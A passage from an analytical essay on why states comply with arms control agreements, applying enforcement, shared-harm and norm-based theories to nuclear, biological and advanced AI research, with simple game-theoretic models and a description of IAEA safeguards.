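Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) put the odds of an agreement that serves American interests at "slim to nonexistent". The same institute published Trachtenberg, Dodge, and Koch and colleagues, so these judgements are not independent.

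The sceptics are right that a treaty cannot make a government give up something it considers essential. But contrary to the paradox, bitter rivals can make a deal over one weapon while competing over everything else, because a deal in the model requires only that R be greater than P for both sides. Koch and colleagues note that the Obama administration consistently certified Russian compliance with New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, even though some issues were still under discussion. This period included Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia later suspended the treaty, which has since expired, but it had worked for years between hostile states.

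Trachtenberg's main historical example is also weaker than he suggests. He says the ABM Treaty failed because the Soviet Union greatly expanded its offensive forces after signing it. The treaty limited missile defences, so the expansion did not violate it, although it does show that the treaty did not have the effect Washington hoped for. The Krasnoyarsk radar is better evidence of cheating.

Dodge's contrast between American compliance and Russian cheating creates a problem for a theory based on interests. If states comply only when it suits them, interests must explain both. If the United States complies out of respect for law, then something besides interests and punishment matters, at least in some countries.

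### Punishment by the suppliers

Powerful states can also restrain weaker ones without persuading them that restraint is in their interest. They can refuse to sell the necessary materials and equipment, and punish those who obtain them elsewhere. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls the broader aim "advantage", meaning that states satisfied with the existing order try to keep dangerous technology from states that might upset it. This requires a shared interest only among the few states that control the supply.

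Coe and Vaynman apply a similar idea to nuclear weapons in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which explains the regime as collusion among the most powerful states. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but each would lose influence if more countries had the bomb, so both could gain by holding back other states, including their own allies and clients. On this account, many members of the NPT comply because the great powers have made violating the treaty worse for them than complying with it.

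The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how denial works. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, began meeting in London and agreed on common conditions for sales. The group has no treaty, and its members apply the rules through their own export licences.

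In Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections, export controls raise k, the cost of trying to arm, and lower λ, the chance of success. With the earlier values (δ = 0.9, W = 6, V = 2.3, k = 0.1), a surplus S of 1, a 5% chance of detection and a 10% chance of success, the temptation to arm is 0.23 and the expected penalty is about 0.13, so the deal fails. If export controls halve the chance of success, the temptation falls to about 0.07 and the penalty to about 0.09, so the deal holds even though detection has not improved.

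Denial moves the problem of cheating to the suppliers, since each could make money by selling what the others withhold. A small group can watch its members more easily, and Downs and colleagues suggest that a small membership may be what allows some agreements to be deep. But the group's power shrinks as more countries learn to make the equipment themselves. In 1996 they already thought that the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons was weakening the non-proliferation regime. (Proposals to restrict advanced AI chips face the same problem.)

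The suppliers' interests can also change. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. India was still outside the NPT, and the group had been created in response to India's nuclear test. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it now wanted India as a partner. The exemption would have been harder to obtain if the group's members had applied the rule for its own sake.

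### Measuring interests without circular reasoning

This view can become true by definition, because one can say that a state acted in its interest whether it complies or cheats. To show that New START held only because neither side wanted more weapons, one needs evidence beyond the fact that it held. Downs and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that working out which treaties are possible from states' estimated preferences would be "hopelessly circular".

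Governments' public objections to an agreement may not be their real reasons for opposing it. The Reagan administration objected that a ban on anti-satellite weapons could not be adequately verified, which, taken at face value, supports the view that agreements depend on monitoring. But an analysis cited by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1985 found that many of the officials involved opposed any such ban. Better verification would probably not have changed their minds.

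Military doctrine is more useful, especially war plans and exercises. An army that trains to fight with a weapon and has no substitute for it gives up a lot under a ban. If its commanders have never found a use for the weapon, it gives up little, and its compliance is weak evidence about enforcement. Budgets can also help to estimate depth, although secret programmes may not appear in published ones. A government that was already winding down a programme before negotiations began gives up less than one that was expanding it.

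Internal records can show what a government wanted and what punishment it expected, which its behaviour alone may not. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes, but the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein still valued such weapons, mainly because of Iran. Iraq had therefore given up something it wanted, which suggests that outside pressure worked better than it seemed at the time.

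The best evidence for testing this view dates from before a government decides whether to comply. Officials who have abandoned a programme have reason to say that it was never much use, and years under an agreement can change what they want. Earlier records could show that the view is wrong if a government complied even though it wanted the forbidden capability, expected to keep it secret and feared no punishment. It would also be hard to explain, on this view, why a government cheated at great risk to build a weapon its own planners considered useless.

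## The view that compliance depends on who bears the harm

On this view, a party refrains from dangerous research to the extent that it expects the harm to fall on itself. A virus that escapes from a secret laboratory, for example, can infect the cheater's own citizens even if no other government finds out. Sanctions, by contrast, deter cheating only if other governments notice it and are willing to respond.

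An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or group that caused it. Dangerous research can also bring a positional gain, the advantage a cheater gets by moving ahead of its rivals. A government that weighs this gain against only its own share of the harm may go ahead with work that leaves the world much worse off.

### Weapons, accidents and published knowledge

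Dual-use research can cause harm through deliberate use, through accidents, or through published knowledge that someone else misuses. A state that builds a weapon to threaten a neighbour wants the neighbour to bear the harm. People who cause an accident may be among its victims. Researchers who publish get credit at once, while the harm from misuse may come years later and far away.

| | Deliberate use against rivals | Accidents | Knowledge that others misuse |
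|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Falls mainly on the target, unless it can retaliate | Fallout or an accidental war can reach the owner and neutral countries | A bomb design is of little use without fissile material |
| **Contagious pathogens** | Hard to aim, and can spread back to the attacker | A leak can start a pandemic | Published methods can help anyone with a suitable laboratory |
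| **Advanced AI** | Falls on rivals, if the developer keeps control of the system | A failure in a powerful system could harm everyone | Anyone who obtains the code can copy and run it |

The cells differ in degree. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that even nuclear weapons endanger their owners. American and Soviet warning systems several times reported attacks that were not happening. President Eisenhower accepted a danger to his own country for a military advantage when he let commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. He knew that this made an unintended war more likely.

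AI is the hardest case to classify because people disagree about whether developers will keep control of advanced systems. Those who expect developers to keep control tend to see the systems as weapons, whose harm falls on the other side, while those who expect developers to lose control see something closer to a contagious pathogen. Theft adds to the danger either way. Criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed, and someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, not just a design.

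### Adding harm to the compliance condition

Let h be the harm per period that a cheater expects to suffer from its own forbidden work. Cheating is then worth T − h instead of T, and the condition for compliance becomes:

**d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − h − R)**

In the base example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9), h = 1 cuts the required detection chance from 11% to about 6% per period. With h = 2, the expected harm cancels the whole temptation, and the party complies even with no chance of detection.

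The effect is much weaker if the harm spreads widely. Suppose the whole world can expect harm of 2 per period, divided evenly among its people. A state with a twentieth of the world's population counts only its own share, 0.1, so the required detection chance hardly changes. The total harm would have to reach 40 before that state stopped out of self-interest. This kind of restraint is therefore most plausible in extreme cases, such as mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) and experiments that could start a pandemic.

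The harm also affects a party's compliance only if the party expects it. A government that trusts its laboratories to be safe will estimate h as near zero, whatever the true risk. An accident can correct that belief, but only after the harm has occurred.

The 1963 test ban fits this view fairly well. Its three original parties gave up the tests that spread fallout over their own populations but kept the underground ones, though the monitoring explanation predicts the same result. France and China stayed out of the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Both were behind in the nuclear race and had more to gain from each test. France held its later atmospheric tests in Polynesia, which kept most of the local fallout away from most French voters.

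### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why teams may not be careful even when a disaster would hurt them all equally. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, so e measures the enmity between the teams. Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and µ, and when µ is high, reducing safety gives little advantage.

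Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. In return, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), so the chance of disaster is:

**1 − µ / (e × n)**

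Teams cut corners when µ is smaller than enmity (e) times the number of teams (n), and take full precautions otherwise. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk. Every team would suffer the disaster in full, yet they cut corners because a careful team is still exposed to its rivals' carelessness.

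In the model, the risk with two teams and e = 1 rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. In the later model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk. Inspections that detect cheating may therefore also affect the risk if they reveal how close the race is.

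Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, ask in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* when a shared danger is large enough to change the race. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a loss c for the risk of catastrophe.

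Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before the cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, if:

**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

If c is larger than the left side, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do what the other does. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. The payoffs for a low and a high cost of catastrophe are as follows.

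| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With c = 3, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will do so too, since 3 is better than 1. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would still need ways to verify each other's pace. A large shared danger can replace punishment in this model, but each side still needs reassurance about the other. (RAND has since published a 2026 model of mutual restraint.)

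This result depends on an assumption that they acknowledge might be wrong. In their model, the catastrophe does the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do, so once one has accelerated, the other adds no danger by accelerating too. If the second country added another 3 to the harm, accelerating together would be worth 0 to each, and holding back against an accelerating rival would be worth 1. Each country would then keep to the baseline whatever the other did. In the compliance condition, h should therefore include only the harm that a party could avoid by complying.

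### Trading knowledge for restraint

A country that leads a race may also suffer from accidents in its rival's laboratories, which gives it a reason to offer the rival something in return for stopping. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader offers knowledge. One of two states starts several discoveries ahead. In each period, either state can fund research that may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Ordinary discoveries bring in income, and more if the rival lacks them. One discovery will eventually be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.

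Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader withholds its knowledge or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. The pact makes the leader certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

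Each side keeps the pact only if the gap between leader and laggard makes it worthwhile. In one numerical example from Stafford and Trager, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The pact works if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears losing. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. A larger penalty can therefore make a deal possible by making the leader more afraid of a race.

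This pattern changes when accidents harm both sides. If the harm is great enough, the leader will keep sharing even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, just to stop it from experimenting. A laggard that is far behind may also give up without a pact if ordinary discoveries are worth little.

Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing when paying it would fail. A laggard that accepts cash falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Once it is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying, so the laggard would rather resume racing before that point. The leader foresees this and stops paying earlier still, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment until the deal collapses. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to credibly threaten to resume racing. Stafford and Trager find that the problem with cash is worst when ordinary discoveries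 come quickly and the breakthrough is far off, though in other cases only cash works.

The pact can survive even without monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret has to pay for the work and may cause an accident that exposes it, while the leader would have shared useful discoveries with it anyway. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile under some of the model's parameter values. When it is worthwhile, the leader refuses the deal from the start.

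Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a real example. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states refused to accept permanent inferiority without something in return. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise access to peaceful nuclear technology.

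The historical evidence is mixed. One cited scholar argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping treaty members and also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Other studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The model may be too optimistic here, because its leader keeps moving ahead as the laggard learns. But the nuclear powers already had the bomb, so any help that was also useful for weapons shortened other states' path to it.

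### One group is enough

With many parties, someone may go ahead by mistake even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that each want to act only if the result would benefit everyone. Each judges the benefit separately and may be wrong. If the work is in fact harmful and each of N groups has a chance p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

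**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value often wins the auction.

In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than the information would. Bostrom and colleagues are unsure whether the magazine was wrong to publish. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

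The formula assumes that the groups err independently. If all 20 rely on the same data and training, they are likely to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead may be closer to 5%. Rivals that work in secret and distrust one another's data probably judge more independently than colleagues in one field.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups should share information, demand a larger expected benefit when many others could act, or accept a joint decision even if they disagree with it. If five groups each have a 16% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful experiment and each decides alone, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, whereas a majority favours it only about 3% of the time. But outvoted groups must obey a decision they believe is mistaken, so compliance remains a problem.

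Critics think the curse matters less in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether their rule would have improved history, since many reforms and discoveries began with people who defied the majority. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replies that institutions already catch many errors. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful malaria drug on for testing, because later trials exist to find its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, badly regulated fields and small risks of extreme harm, and gives flu gain-of-function research as an example. This seems right, because a society can withstand many failed inventions, but past successes are weak evidence about experiments where one mistake could cause a pandemic.

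In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett makes a related distinction between global benefits that depend on mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do, and those that depend on the weakest link, the state that contributes least. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classifies nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint. One more nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, but the other states' restraint is still very valuable. A ban on creating a pandemic pathogen also requires restraint, but its success depends on the weakest link, because one leak can cancel the benefit of everyone else's compliance. The same parties may therefore have a better reason to comply with such a ban than with a non-proliferation agreement, but still be less safe under it.

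### When each side thinks itself safer

Shared danger deters a party only if it believes that holding back would reduce the danger. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he decided to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened humanity. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues and helped to start the British project. He still believed in the danger but now thought that restraint would leave the weapon to a worse owner. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

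Some physicists on the American project also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The worry rested on a flawed calculation, but according to Stafford and colleagues, it lasted until the first test in July 1945. They attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, however, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the test went ahead. Perhaps the physicists thought the risk was tiny by then, in which case h was close to zero for them even though the possible harm was unlimited.

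Suppose a government expects accidents in its own project to cause it 1 unit of harm per period, but believes the project will stop a more careless rival from causing 2 units. Cheating then seems to protect the government, so h is −1, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to about 17%. Two rivals can each believe the other is more careless, although at least one must be wrong.

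Better safety can increase the temptation to break an agreement. If a new precaution reduces h from 2 to 1, a party that would have complied without monitoring now needs a 6% chance of detection to deter it. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect in their model, where states sometimes respond to safety improvements by using more powerful and riskier versions of a technology. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the overall risk. In a bitter rivalry, a capable state that has fallen behind is especially willing to gamble, because it can still win but only by taking more risk.

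Coordination can also fail if only one country is sceptical about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the cost of catastrophe. In the example above, suppose one country believes that c is 3 and the other believes it is 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it expects the race to leave it worse off.

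## The view that compliance depends on rules, norms and professional ties

In the explanations so far, a government decides whether to cheat by weighing what it would gain against what it would lose. But a ministry can also break a treaty because it misreads a clause or has nobody to collect the required figures. And some officials never consider cheating, even when the gains would outweigh the losses, because they think it is wrong or because following the rule has become part of their job.

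### Breaches nobody planned

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. He had been the State Department's chief lawyer under President Kennedy, and she had been a senior official in the US Air Force. Their approach became known as the managerial school because it treats most non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

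Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes don't claim to have measured how often states comply, and doubt that anyone could. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume that compliance is the normal case. Governments have little time to reassess the value of every promise, and bureaucracies operate by rules, so an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who are used to following the text.

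Many disputes arise because a treaty's text is unclear. The Soviet Union put some early-warning radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably still the "periphery" where the ABM Treaty allowed them. The United States also tested the limits by covering missile silos with shelters during construction, although the 1972 agreement on launchers forbade deliberate concealment.

Other breaches happen because states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Large changes also take years, and the delay can look like cheating. START gave the two sides seven years to make their cuts.

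Sanctions do little about these causes. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, financial and technical help, and regular reporting. If a state still doesn't comply, they say the others should keep demanding explanations and deal with each excuse in turn, until it has to either comply or openly admit a deliberate violation.

The repeated game from the opening section shows how much a harsher policy could reduce the value of an agreement. With the same values (R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9) and a 10% chance in each period that some party breaches by accident, ending the agreement at the first breach lowers its value to each party from 30 to about 20.5. An open race has a value of 10, so punishing honest mistakes removes almost half of the gain from having an agreement. But forgiving mistakes makes cheating harder to deter. If a cheater can pass off half of its discovered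 violations as mistakes, the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles, from 11% to 22%.

Chayes and Chayes count the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute as a success for persuasion, because the Soviet Union eventually gave up its claim that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute, which is a form of punishment. Some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build this one even further inland.

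*On Compliance* contains no direct reply to Downs and colleagues, who objected three years later that high compliance may only mean that the treaties were easy to comply with. Its best answer is that treaties can start easy and become demanding. In 1985 governments signed an ozone convention that required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by then. Chayes and Chayes also discuss the ABM Treaty and the NPT, which deal with matters of national survival.

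However, these harder cases involved a good deal of coercion. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in flagrant cases, so they differ from the enforcement school mainly over how common such cases are. Their three causes also fail to explain breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, even though these causes should work best for environmental treaties. The protocol's text was clear, its members had enough time, and those with more political capacity complied no better.

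### Laboratories a state cannot see

A government's capacity to carry out its promises matters more for dual-use research than for most arms control. Any government can stop its own test explosions by not ordering them, but to keep a promise about dangerous pathogens or centrifuge parts, it has to control universities, companies and traders. That takes laws, licences, trained inspectors and customs officers who can recognise restricted goods. Even rich states fail at this. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's secret nuclear programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably greatest.

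The UN Security Council addressed this problem in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. Shortly before, investigators had exposed a network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the NPT and the BWC. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw attempts by those actors to obtain them. They must also account for and secure related materials, and control their borders and exports.

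A committee of the Security Council collects reports on what states have done and matches states that need help with those that offer it. The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for failing to comply. This approach is close to what the managerial school recommends, except that the Council imposed the duties instead of leaving all states to negotiate them.

A government's report to the committee can list laws that nobody enforces. The resolution also lets each government decide which controls are appropriate, and many risky experiments have a legitimate purpose and involve no weapon. Its definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone working under a state's lawful authority, so the controls do little to restrain a government's own secret laboratory.

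Domestic institutions sometimes restrain the government. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences, but Congress insisted that it respect the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which prohibited testing components of such defences. The Pentagon set up a separate legal unit to review each proposed test. The unit usually approved a device because low power or some other limitation kept it from working as a real component.

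Chayes and Chayes believe that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, outsiders could not always see the limitations, and Washington would probably have rejected the same argument from Moscow. Domestic law can therefore make a government comply without its rival being able to tell. For this to work, the country also needs a legislature or courts that the government cannot ignore.

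### Norm or prudence

Some political scientists go further and argue that states can come to regard a weapon as unacceptable. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) asks why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. It had a monopoly and then a huge lead for about a decade, and it later accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

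Part of her answer is a norm, a shared expectation about right and wrong behaviour, which became strong enough for leaders to call it a taboo. Because of this stigma, using nuclear weapons would outrage allies and voters, which makes it politically damaging. The norm can also become part of a state's identity, so that officials reject nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do, and when the norm is strongest, nobody proposes it.

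Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the stigma on chemical weapons owes much to accident. In 1899 the Hague Conference banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, largely because delegates thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which strengthened the case for a ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war. In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald say that it would have been very effective and that there was no threat of retaliation.

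The stigma did not protect everyone. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied having used chemical weapons. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, takes these denials as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. They do suggest that both sides expected to be condemned for using such weapons, but that expectation did not prevent the attack.

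Records of private deliberations can help show whether a norm or prudence restrained leaders. If leaders were only being prudent, they should discuss retaliation, escalation, costs and whether the weapon would work. If a norm influenced them, some should call the weapon wrong in itself, or complain that other people's moral objections limit their choices. Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few officials who doubted that the United States should use the bomb, but later it was those who wanted to use it.

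Some of the best records on the nuclear taboo are from the US National Security Council in the spring of 1953, when President Eisenhower was looking for a way to end the Korean War. He and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles thought world opinion made using the bomb impossible for the time being. Both men wanted to get rid of the taboo and had no reason to invent it in private, so this is good evidence that it existed.

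The Korean War is weaker evidence that the nuclear taboo would have held. Eisenhower and Dulles treated the taboo as a disadvantage of using the bomb, created by other people's opinions. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to use atomic weapons against China if the peace talks failed, but the talks succeeded a few weeks later. Tannenwald accepts that luck played a part. President Truman's earlier refusal to use the bomb in Korea looks more like personal conviction, but some of the evidence is what he and his colleagues said years afterwards.

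Whether a party's officials merely fear others' outrage at cheating or share it is especially important for secret research, because others' outrage can deter only a party that might be caught. In the base example, outrage that lowers an exposed cheater's payoff by 1 per period reduces P to 0 and cuts the required chance of detection from 11% to about 7%. Repugnance among the party's own officials lowers the value of cheating itself, as expected harm does, so enough of it deters the party even if nobody will ever find out.

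The taboo may also be weaker than it looks. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mostly by military usefulness. Survey respondents do not make nuclear decisions, but leaders who fear public outrage may be overestimating it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises scholars for treating norms as fixed and overlooking how people contest them. Such disputes may matter more as nuclear weapons become more precise. In a later article, Tannenwald acknowledges that rationalists could explain the taboo as a sensible convention about uniquely destructive weapons, so the evidence may never fully separate the normative and rationalist explanations.

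### What experts can do

Experts can change what governments think is in their interest. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studies an "epistemic community", a network of specialists with recognised authority in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Its members were American physicists, economists and strategists who developed a theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study on defence against nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort.

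If that was true, missile defences would mostly provoke the other side into building more missiles, and both sides would do better to limit them. Adler argues that the US government negotiated on the basis of the community's ideas, that these ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and that the ABM Treaty embodied them. On this account, the experts helped to create the shared interest in restraint that the models assume. But the US government chose which experts to follow, and missile defences at the time were expensive and easy to overwhelm. Both governments may have accepted the ideas partly because they suited their budgets.

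Scientists may also be able to enforce rules among themselves. Chayes and Chayes cite research by Elinor Ostrom and Robert Ellickson on small communities that enforce norms without help from a higher authority. Biologists in a specialised field have some of the same advantages. They read each other's papers, review each other's grant applications and often know who works with which organism. A journal can reject a paper, a funder can withdraw its money, and colleagues can refuse to collaborate. These sanctions take little effort, and the scientists who impose them learn about violations through their ordinary work, without foreign inspectors.

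The 1974 moratorium on gene-splicing experiments relied on professional pressure. Such pressure works best on scientists who need to publish. It works much less well on those in a secret state programme, like the Soviet one, whose pay and status do not depend on foreign colleagues. Companies can also weaken it by rewarding researchers for keeping results secret. Journals are further limited because they usually see a paper only after the experiment is over.

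### Use and research

Most of the evidence for taboos concerns the use of weapons. Other governments can usually tell from victims' injuries what kind of weapon was used, whereas researchers can keep their work secret or describe it as defensive. Price and Tannenwald report that delegates to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 accepted a complete ban on using gas partly because it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. Germany discovered nerve agents in the 1930s and stockpiled them during the Second World War, but did not use them in battle. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 250 bombs to 1,187 between 1949 and 1953, when, according to Tannenwald, the nuclear taboo was emerging.

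A norm against using a weapon can also slow research on it by reducing demand. Armies were poorly prepared for chemical warfare in the Second World War, partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's reluctance to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons delayed planning for their battlefield use, which made them less practical in Korea. She also notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once expected to acquire nuclear weapons as the latest military technology, and that few people think this way now. The norm may have contributed to that change, although cost, outside pressure and the NPT could also explain it.

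In the thesis *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Preczewski, an American army officer, finds that norms influence policy on possessing nuclear weapons as well as on using them, but not necessarily in the same way. One likely reason is that people can justify having or studying a weapon more easily than using it. A biologist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to design a vaccine may not feel that she is breaking a taboo, and the same is true of a government that studies a weapon because it suspects a rival of building one.

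## Does inspection find nuclear cheating in time?

A government can hide the design of a bomb in an office, but the bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to get. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. To get 25 kg of it, a state needs at least three and a half tonnes of natural uranium and a plant that can separate uranium-235 from nearly identical atoms. Plutonium forms in reactors, and the state must then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel. Operators can count and weigh both materials, and instruments can identify them by their radiation. So if monitoring can make any agreement on dual-use research hold, it should be able to do so for a nuclear agreement.

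### From declaration to inspection

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state declares its stocks and supplies the designs of its nuclear plants. Until 1992, a state could submit a design as late as 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. The revised rule requires a state to send early design information as soon as it decides to build, according to the IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary. Inspectors then have years to work out where to put cameras and measuring instruments.

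The state divides its plants into accounting areas. In each area, the operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, measure a selection of items themselves, and send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA also checks each country's declared imports against other countries' declared exports. It reports mismatches down to about 0.002 of a bomb's worth, or 16 grams of plutonium.

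Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared. The IAEA makes more than 3,000 field checks a year at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

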